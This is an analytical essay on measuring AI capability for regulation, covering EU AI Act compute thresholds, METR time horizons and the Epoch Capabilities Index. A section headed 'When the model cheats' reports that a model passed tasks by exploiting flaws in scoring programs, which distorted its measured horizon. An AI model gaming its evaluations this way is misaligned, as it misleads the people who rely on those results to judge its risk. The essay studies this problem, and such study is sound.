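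Effective compute therefore brings back the problem of nomic measurement. Compute was attractive because a regulator could count it without first deciding how to measure capability. Converting it into effective compute requires a measure of capability, and the result can be no more trustworthy than that measure. A regulator with a test good enough for the conversion could base the threshold on the test directly.

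Effective compute also loses most of the practical advantages of raw compute. A company can only forecast its model's effective compute before training, and outsiders can't check it without learning about the company's methods. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now. They think it could become a summary measure built from an agreed set of tests, useful in the way GDP per person is. They also think companies can already use it internally to decide when to run new safety evaluations.

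To catch false reports, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers declare. This could expose a company that hid part of its training run, but it could equally flag one that found a better method, or distilled a larger model, and reported its compute honestly. The check works only if the relation between compute and performance is stable enough for an unusually good result to be evidence of false reporting.

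### Whether to lower the threshold or raise it

Which way a threshold should move depends on what the regulator wants to keep fixed. Starting again from 10^25 operations, three years of steady change would give very different thresholds:

| What stays fixed | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|
| Number of operations | 10^25 |
| Level of capability, if efficiency improves threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 |
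| Distance behind the largest training runs, if they grow fourfold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 |

The last two differ by a factor of about 1,700. Evidence about AI models can't settle which to use, because they answer different questions. Someone who fears that a particular ability will spread to more and more people should lower the threshold, while someone who mainly wants warning of new abilities can raise it as the leading models grow.

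If the aim is to keep the level of risk fixed, the threshold could rise or fall. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency improvement as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. Society may learn to cope with a given ability, for example because defenders get access to better AI too, and then the threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or rise. Regulators may also discover that models they worried about are fairly harmless. But if attackers became more numerous or institutions weaker, an ability that society had learned to cope with could become dangerous again.

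The falling cost of compute is a separate reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. At that rate, the cost of a 10^25 run falls from $7 million to $3.5 million after about two years and $1.75 million after four. More small companies and universities could then afford to train models above the threshold, and the regulator would have more models to examine. But cheaper chips don't make a model with a given amount of compute any safer, so a regulator who raises the threshold to save work is accepting more risk and should say so.

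Better algorithms create the same conflict on their own. They let a developer do more with 10^25 operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let many more developers build powerful models, so a lower threshold would cover large numbers of startups and academics.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably don't pose systemic risks, and that a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They want the authorities to review the threshold twice a year, based on how many models it captures, how much recent models have improved and how fast efficiency is rising. Heim is one of the study's four authors, so its agreement with his earlier work on using compute as a filter is not independent support. Erben and colleagues acknowledge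 that their advice could date quickly, and write that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier.

Their proposal doesn't try to keep capability fixed, which they regard as increasingly difficult. That seems right for a first filter, given how little anyone knows about efficiency. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model above 10^26 operations, the filter should catch that model. But two or three years later, another developer may be able to reproduce the ability with far less compute, and only an individual designation by the Commission would catch the new model.

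A regulator could also avoid repeated revisions by defining the threshold relative to the leading models. Both studies mention a version that would set it at one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise automatically when someone trained a larger model.

This fits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which refers to the most advanced models. But a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, which would be above the line in this example, would drop below it if a competitor trained a model with 10^27, even though the first model would be just as dangerous. Companies would also need to know the size of their competitors' training runs, which are often secret. And one wasteful run could raise the threshold enough to exempt several capable models. Erben and colleagues suggest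 using the overall trend in leading models' compute instead, which would make the threshold less sensitive to a single run. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even an automatic threshold when they learn more about the risks.

### The EU's unfinished revision

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a secondary rule that doesn't require lawmakers to reopen the Act. The article gives algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as examples of developments to consider. Heim and Koessler point out that hardware efficiency affects who can afford a training run but not how dangerous the resulting model is. They also criticise the article for leaving out better knowledge of the risks and changes in society.

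Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons, for *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that by spring 2025 large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown a company could reach the frontier with less compute. The first is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it. Regnier said the Commission should adjust the number over time and add capability benchmarks. Pinsent Masons noted that raising the threshold would also fit the Commission's promise to cut red tape.

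France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

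In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published six studies by outside experts, including the one by Erben and colleagues. Another proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities, which would let the Commission judge models by what they can do instead of inferring it from compute. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* (2025) that the collection also includes several possible thresholds for systemic risk and tiers of duties that depend on risk. These proposals are not the Commission's official position.

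A third study, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025), addresses a risk that compute hardly tracks. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model, whether through an app or through software that connects to it. A biased model that advises a hundred million people can do widespread harm even if it is far from the technological frontier. The study proposes that providers report their user numbers once these pass a certain level. Counting users also avoids the drift from algorithmic efficiency, because a given number of users represents the same reach however the company trained the model. But a user count would be useless for spotting a model that just a few attackers could use to cause a catastrophe.

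In early 2026, the Commission seemed ready to revisit the compute threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays a report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. The Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, although it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them that year. This order is a little worrying, because a new threshold would need revising again before long, whereas better criteria could help the Commission find dangerous models that any compute threshold would miss.

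By April the Commission still hadn't committed to updating the threshold, though experts and EU governments had urged it to. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the coming months. He saw the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and stay predictable for companies.

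The Omnibus, the EU's first substantive amendment to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for many high-risk uses of AI, but the duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, kept their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August.

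In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, defended the Act's ability to keep pace with AI. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that she cited advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, and that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. The Commission appears not to have set a new compute threshold by late November 2026, so it was still enforcing one chosen to fit the leading models of 2023.

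## Can human working time serve as a fixed ruler for AI ability?

Compute is easy to count but only loosely related to what a model can do. METR measures ability more directly and reports the result in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours. It usually finishes them much faster than people do, and the horizon doesn't show how long it can run unattended.

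METR holds fixed a set of tasks and the times that particular people took to do them. The hour looks like an ideal reference standard because it is the same length for every model in every year, but it is only the unit for those times.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person no more than half a minute. The rest take between one minute and 30 hours. Converting data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster takes about eight. A computer program scores every result.

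Next they timed people. Most were contractors with about five years of experience, who earned bonuses for finishing a task and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. For seven research tasks, they instead fixed the time at about eight hours and used people's average score as the pass mark.

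They then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and α is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve of item response theory, except that Kwa and colleagues set each task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time instead of estimating it from the models' results. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the chance of success is 50%.

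Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 shows how the numbers fit together. On the original suite, METR put its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. With logarithms to base 2, each unit is one doubling of length. The two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, which is about 3.42 doublings. Since σ(1.39) is 80%,

α ≈ 1.39/3.42 ≈ 0.4 per doubling

An eight-hour task is 480/289, or 1.66, times as long as the 50% horizon, which is another 0.73 doublings. The predicted success rate is therefore

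σ(−0.4 × 0.73) ≈ 43%

The curve is so shallow that the point where it crosses 50% is hard to locate. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded five percentage points more often on tasks near its horizon, and the slope had stayed the same, the horizon would have been almost seven hours. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is too wide to determine whether Opus 4.5 was above or below a threshold of eight hours.

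### The same model on a revised suite

In January, METR (2026) released a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or listed time of 53 others, bringing the total to 228 tasks. On this suite, Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes.

Opus 4.5, the formula and the 50% success rate all stayed the same, but only about 102 tasks carried over unchanged. METR had also switched to different testing software, which gave somewhat different results even on the old tasks. Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 270 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164, though some of this was chance variation between runs.

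An extra 31 minutes is far smaller than the confidence interval. Other models' horizons changed much more proportionally. GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The ratios between models also changed, which would not happen if the new suite had only changed the units. The horizon of Opus 4.5 was 34 times that of this GPT-4 on the old suite and 89 times on the new one. The estimated rate of progress since 2023 was also faster on the new suite, with horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

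METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it accepted "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" to get a better suite. That seems reasonable, and METR published the old and new values side by side so readers could see the effect. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the confidence interval for Opus 4.5. However, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

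In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve a little too shallow and raised the horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, although the models and tasks had not changed.

While checking for similar problems, METR found that better results on easy tasks can shorten a model's measured time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, which dropped to nine when METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, which pushes the 50% point further out. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

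A model's measured horizon can fall when its performance improves, but even a simple tripwire needs better performance to give a higher reading. METR found that using one slope for all models, which should reduce this problem, also predicted unseen results better. The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. Leaving out tasks with public descriptions cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it did very well on a few public research tasks.

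### Whose time is it?

Kwa and colleagues also compared how long contractors and METR staff took to make some real repairs to METR's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. If a model succeeds at half of repairs like that one, its time horizon is over an hour when measured by the contractors' times but about five minutes when measured by the staff's.

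The models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. METR chose this standard, much as the Royal Society's committee chose 29.8 inches of mercury. The choice does no harm if METR keeps to it and people remember it when they read the numbers.

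Keeping to this standard may be difficult. Anyone can reproduce a pressure of 29.8 inches, but "a contractor with five years of experience" is harder to reproduce, much like the hottest water John Fowler's hand could bear. METR can keep using the times it has recorded, but it needs comparable people to time each new task. For most of the longer tasks, it discarded attempts in which people had used forbidden AI tools, though it allowed AI tools on the seven research tasks. As programmers come to rely on AI, it may get harder to find people who are still practised at working without it.

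People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR used only those successes to set the times. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed the longest tended to give up. When Kwa and colleagues scored the contractors the way they score models, the contractors' 50% horizon was only about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or moving on. Still, an "eight-hour task" is often one that most people who tried it did not finish.

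When METR has no human completion times for a task, it uses estimates, which can be poor. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR's data listed the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true task length, and that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to have been overestimated, so these errors make models that solve them look better than they should. METR's rough correction would lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, but METR warns that this figure is very uncertain.

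Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the whole measure depends on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of people. METR's main defence is that its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even large errors in the times barely affect the trend. This is a good defence of the trend, but it is much less help to a regulator who sets a threshold at a particular number of hours, because a twofold error could change whether a model falls above or below it.

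### Why should longer tasks be harder?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord considers a simple theory of why time might matter. Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

If a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, and has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, it has a 25% chance of completing one of length 2h. This theory can be tested because it implies that the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. METR found that other reasonable curves could raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, but doubling Opus 4.5's would only bring it to 54 minutes. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 50%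 horizons four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, while the theory implies about three times. A constant chance of failure is therefore a rough approximation at best.

Ord thinks the clear trend in METR's results suggests that they measure something real. But he notes that some spatial puzzles are quick for people and hard for AI, and that AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people extremely long. Time horizons also vary widely with the kind of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and using it. METR's January list of limitations puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

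Tasks of similar length also vary in difficulty for AI within METR's suite. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. A model with a two-hour horizon might be completely reliable at a particular cyberattack that takes a person two hours, or even ten. Someone worried about that attack would learn more by testing the model on it directly.

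### Hours or doublings?

METR's formula treats each doubling of task length as an equal step in difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from eight hours to sixteen. On this assumption, a model's ability is log h, the logarithm of its horizon. If ability rises steadily, the horizon grows exponentially. The steep curve that made METR's chart famous can therefore show the same progress as a straight line plotting log h.

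There is a good argument for paying more attention to the straight line. When people differ in skill or knowledge, their times tend to differ by multiples. The staff member who made a repair in 5 minutes instead of 81 was faster mostly because they knew the code, not because they were 16 times as capable a programmer. If hard tasks take people exponentially longer, then exponential growth in horizons may partly reflect how people work, and models may be improving more steadily than they appear to be when measured in hours.

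Treating hours as equal units of ability also implies that the step from Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, was larger than all the progress in AI before it. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised suite and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, a difference of 399 minutes. The March correction doesn't remove this odd result, because the 719 figure already includes the correction and the 320 figure doesn't.

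Hours may still be the right unit for some questions. If a model does work that a criminal would otherwise have to hire a programmer for 40 hours to do, it saves the criminal 40 hours of wages, whatever this implies about the model's ability. But METR warns that doubling a model's horizon does not double how much work people can hand over to it. People still have to check the results, and failures on longer tasks may take longer to fix.

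The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether difficulty really rises with the logarithm of time. They used METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks, but estimated how hard each task was for AI and let the relation between difficulty and time bend. In simplified form, their model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × f(log t)

where p is the chance of success, a is the AI model's ability, b is a constant and f is the curve they fitted. METR's assumption is that f is a straight line.

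It was nearly straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's method with a shared slope. One possible reason for the flat stretch is that short tasks include a lot of reading. In recordings of people at work, Kwa and colleagues found that reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took a quarter to three-quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes.

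Nguyen and Fithian then compared their estimates of each model's ability with METR's horizons and found an almost perfect match after rescaling. METR's horizons may therefore measure general ability on this suite better than they measure the length of task a model can do. But the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the nearly straight line continues beyond that. Their ability scores also depend on the assumed shape of the success curve, so the scores can't prove that every doubling is an equal step.

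Measuring AI ability in hours can also make a safety margin look larger than it is. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at 40 hours and plans to strengthen its safeguards at 32. That eight-hour margin is only about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every 131 days, the developer has about six weeks. Strengthening them at ten hours, a quarter of the threshold, would give it almost nine months.

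### When the model cheats

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs with keywords and language models, has people check them, and normally counts them as failures. In June, METR (2026) reported that this choice had a huge effect on its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
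|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR said none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

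Each way of counting assumes something about what Sol could have done honestly. Counting a cheat as a failure is right if Sol couldn't have completed the task properly, but too harsh if it could have. Counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most useful for measuring a strong model, so it isn't a neutral choice either.

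With a threshold of 40 hours, Sol would fall below it on the first count and above it on the other two. METR's usual rule makes different models' results comparable and prevents a model from getting a high time horizon by cheating. But for a risk threshold, a low result could be falsely reassuring. A model that gets around a scoring program may be more dangerous than one that fails without cheating. The usual rule gives both the same score, so the cheating should be treated as separate evidence.

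### Using the horizon to judge risk

In its January list of limitations, METR also argues that the measure is worth having because it turns a test score into something people can picture and covers models from GPT-2, with a horizon of about two seconds, to ones that can do hours of work. METR has always cared more about the trend than about any single model's horizon. Errors in the tasks affect the trend less because they tend to raise or lower every model's horizon together.

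Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a forecast of when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The forecast date would be about 0.6 years later if every horizon were really half as long as measured, and 4.8 years later if horizons took twice as long to double. An error of 0.6 years is small for a forecast of the next decade but large for a company deciding whether a finished model is safe to release.

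Evaluators have used the horizon more modestly, to check that a new model isn't a surprising jump in ability, as METR did for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to let a model automate AI research or copy itself and operate outside human control. It estimated the new model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. This was in line with the trend and helped METR conclude that the model was a "low-risk incremental improvement". METR also considered whether OpenAI had made risky changes to the model's design, training or tools. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published report.

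This seems a sensible use of an imprecise measure. METR could compare two models released a few months apart without knowing what horizon would be dangerous, as long as the suite was stable enough over that time. A sudden jump would have been a reason to look more closely. But the method depends on the earlier judgement that GPT-5 was safe, and many small increases between models can add up to a large one.

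The choice of a 50% success rate also matters. An attacker who can easily try again may do a lot of damage with a model that succeeds 10% of the time, while a model that runs a critical system may need to succeed 99% of the time. METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its present task suite. It estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them.

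The newest models now exceed what the suite can measure. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, say the chart ended with that model. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an economics paper from the same month, follows METR's warning and leaves out every model above 16 hours, then extends the trend to a working year of 2,000 hours. For Sol, METR relied instead on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress.

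## Can different benchmarks be joined into one unchanging scale?

Many other tests have become too easy for AI models, as METR's suite did for Claude Mythos Preview. A benchmark saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, so it no longer shows which of them is better. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, this tends to happen within one to three years. Evaluators then move to a harder benchmark and have to work out how its scores relate to those on the old one.

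Three mathematics benchmarks in Epoch AI's data show why it is difficult to join benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on the competition problems and 27% on FrontierMath, which is much harder still. Comparing GPT-5 with an old model tested only on GSM8K requires knowing how much harder the competition problems are than the word problems. Only five models in the data were tested on both. All five scored at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on the competition problems. These scores show that the competition problems are much harder but not by how much, so the difference has to be estimated using other benchmarks.

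### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. It uses item response theory, treating each benchmark as a single test item. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The discrimination, α, is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is again the logistic curve.

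The equation can also convert scores into abilities. Suppose α is 1, and one model scores 88% on a benchmark while another scores 27%. Since σ(2) is about 88% and σ(−1) is about 27%, the first model's ability is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second's is one unit below it, so the models are three units apart. If α were 0.5, the same scores would put them six units apart.

Discrimination varies a lot in practice. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their expected scores rise at different speeds:

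| Model's ECI | WeirdML (α = 0.08) | ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduces all the scores. One edition of the index used 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, which is at most a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The calculation ignores release dates and training compute, so it doesn't assume that newer or larger models are better.

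Because Epoch AI estimates everything together, new data can change an old model's score. OpenAI's o3 has an ECI of 144.3 in the data for *Interpreting ECI* and 146.8 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. With a threshold of 145, the same model would have been below the line in the first table and above it in the second. Ranks are steadier. When Epoch AI relaxed its rules to include more old models, the largest change was Claude 3 Haiku's fall from 97th to 102nd. More revisions are certain, since Epoch AI keeps adding benchmarks. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that seven had just been added.

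### What the scores leave open

Some features of the scale are pure convention. Multiply every ability and difficulty by a number k, add a constant s to each, and divide every discrimination by k:

(α/k) × ((kC + s) − (kD + s)) = α(C − D)

Every predicted score is the same as before, so no data could show which version is right. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius sets the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. This choice is harmless because it doesn't change the relative sizes of the gaps between models.

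The shape of the curve matters more. Personality Project's *The “New Psychometrics”*, a textbook chapter, writes the chance of success as f(θ − δ), some function of ability minus difficulty, and then asks which function fits best. The logistic curve is a common choice, but others also rise from 0 to 1. Suppose three models score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark with α = 1. The gaps between their abilities depend on the curve:

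| Curve | From 27% to 50% | From 50% to 88% | Second gap ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 − exp(−e^x), which levels off quickly near 100% | 0.79 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| exp(−e^−x), which levels off slowly near 100% | 0.64 | 1.69 | 2.7 |

All three curves put the models in the same order, but depending on the curve, the better pair is slightly further apart than the weaker pair or almost three times as far apart.

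Analysts can use a large set of scores to rule out curves that predict badly. But Epoch AI's equation also assumes that the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, an analyst could stretch any part of the scale, bend each benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores, so the data would determine only the order of the models.

Michell's challenge to psychometrics applies here in practice. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. These equal intervals come from the logistic curve used to fit the index. Epoch AI warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points. It also notes that when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. That match is weaker evidence for equal intervals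 than it seems, because METR also fits a logistic curve.

### Rasch's promise

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a stricter model in which every item has the same discrimination. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes it as the simplest form of the theory. If p is the chance of success, then

log(p/(1 − p)) = C − D

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. For two models, A and B, attempting the same item, subtracting one equation from the other removes the difficulty:

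log odds of A − log odds of B = C_A − C_B

Suppose A has an ability of 3 and B an ability of 1. On an item of difficulty 2, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time. On an item of difficulty 4, they succeed 27% and 5% of the time. A's odds of success are 7.4 times B's on both items. Any set of items that fits the model should therefore give the same gap in ability between A and B, apart from sampling error. A standard needs this kind of invariance so that evaluators can replace old items without changing what the numbers mean.

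The promise fails when benchmarks differ in discrimination, which is how steeply the odds of success rise with capability. A lead of ten ECI points multiplies a model's odds by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. Which benchmark is harder can also depend on the model's score. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at 140 but easier for a model at 150.

Test makers can recover Rasch's property by keeping only items with similar discrimination. AI evaluators who did this might have to discard the benchmarks most relevant to a particular danger. Their scale would also have equal units only for the log odds of success on the remaining items. A one-unit gain on a coding test could still correspond to a large or a small gain in the ability to attack a hospital's network.

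### Anchors

Schools and examination boards have long had to compare people who took different tests. Samuel Livingston of the testing organisation ETS explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* that a computer can give fifty people fifty different sets of questions and adjust each person's score for the difficulty of their set.

The adjustment needs a link between the sets, usually a group of anchor items that appear in both. Suppose an examiner fits the Rasch model separately to last year's test and this year's, setting the average ability to zero each time. The anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.5 on last year's scale and −1.0 on this year's. The items haven't changed, so this year's pupils must be better on average. Adding 1.5 to all of this year's abilities and difficulties puts both years on one scale.

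AI benchmarks rarely share tasks, so models have to serve as the anchors that link them. A model can link two benchmarks only if it was tested on both and its score on each was neither perfect nor extremely low. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

With fuller data, evaluators can model each problem separately instead of treating a whole benchmark as one item. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this in *GIM*, a new benchmark from Meta, by fitting item response theory to 820 problems. They tested 53 configurations, mostly AI models at different reasoning settings, and used five models as judges, two of which were also tested. Their equation adds a term for each judge's leniency because the judges' average marks differed by up to 8.2 percentage points.

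Patel and colleagues also used the statistics to handle missing answers. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer 2.3% of the time, which lowered its average below that of the next-highest setting. When they treated those answers as missing instead of wrong, the highest setting scored higher. Treating them as missing is sensible if a server timed out, but a threshold for real-world use might have to count a model's failure to answer.

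Patel and colleagues also released the difficulty and discrimination of the 615 public problems, so others can place a new model on the same scale without refitting everything. This keeps old values fixed when new models arrive, but it assumes that the problems will have the same relative difficulty for next year's models.

### When equal ability gives unequal scores

Psychometricians have a formal version of that assumption, called measurement invariance:

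P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

In words, once a test-taker's ability is known, its group gives no further information about its score. For people, the groups might be native and non-native speakers. For AI, they might be models from different companies, models from different years, or models with and without training in step-by-step reasoning.

An item that breaks this rule has differential item functioning. The statistical software company Stata defines this as an item behaving differently between groups after matching them on the trait being tested. The matching is essential because if reasoning models average 70% on a benchmark and other models average 40%, the reasoning models may simply be better. But suppose testers compare only models with an ECI of 145, and the reasoning models average 60% on WeirdML while the others average 38%. WeirdML would then be easier for reasoning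 models than for other models of the same ability, so the same score would indicate a different level of ability in each group.

This check is weak because testers have to match the models using other items. Suppose eight items out of ten favour reasoning models by the same amount, and the other two are fair. Matching on the total score makes reasoning models look more able than they are, so the two fair items seem biased against them. The check can find a few odd items, but it can't detect a bias that most of the test shares. This is the problem of nomic measurement again, since the only measure of ability available for the comparison comes from the items being checked.

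### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best-known claim based on the index depends on the index's intervals. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI tracked the highest ECI of any model from December 2021 to December 2025. It compared how well the data fit a single straight line and two lines that meet at a break. The best-fitting break was on 8 April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

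The analysis covers 149 models, but the lines are fitted only to the 17 that set a new record. Epoch AI tested how far the result depended on particular models by repeatedly resampling the data. The rise in speed ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the date of the break from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines beat one in 80% to 90% of the resampled sets, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The early values are also rough. GPT-4's interval ran from 115 to 133, which is more than a year of progress at the faster rate.

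These checks address chance, but not the objection that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Benchmark designers build new tests to separate the newest models, and critics suspect that recent tests distinguish between models more sharply than old ones do. Many recent tests also concentrate on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at.

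Sharper benchmarks can affect the trend even though the equation estimates α for each benchmark. An analyst could take Epoch AI's scale, divide every distance above the April 2024 level by 1.85, and multiply the discrimination of every benchmark above that level by 1.85. This leaves α(C − D) unchanged for a new model on a new benchmark, and changes none of the values for an old model on an old benchmark. Yet the trend becomes a straight line, and the speed-up now appears as a difference in discrimination between old and new benchmarks.

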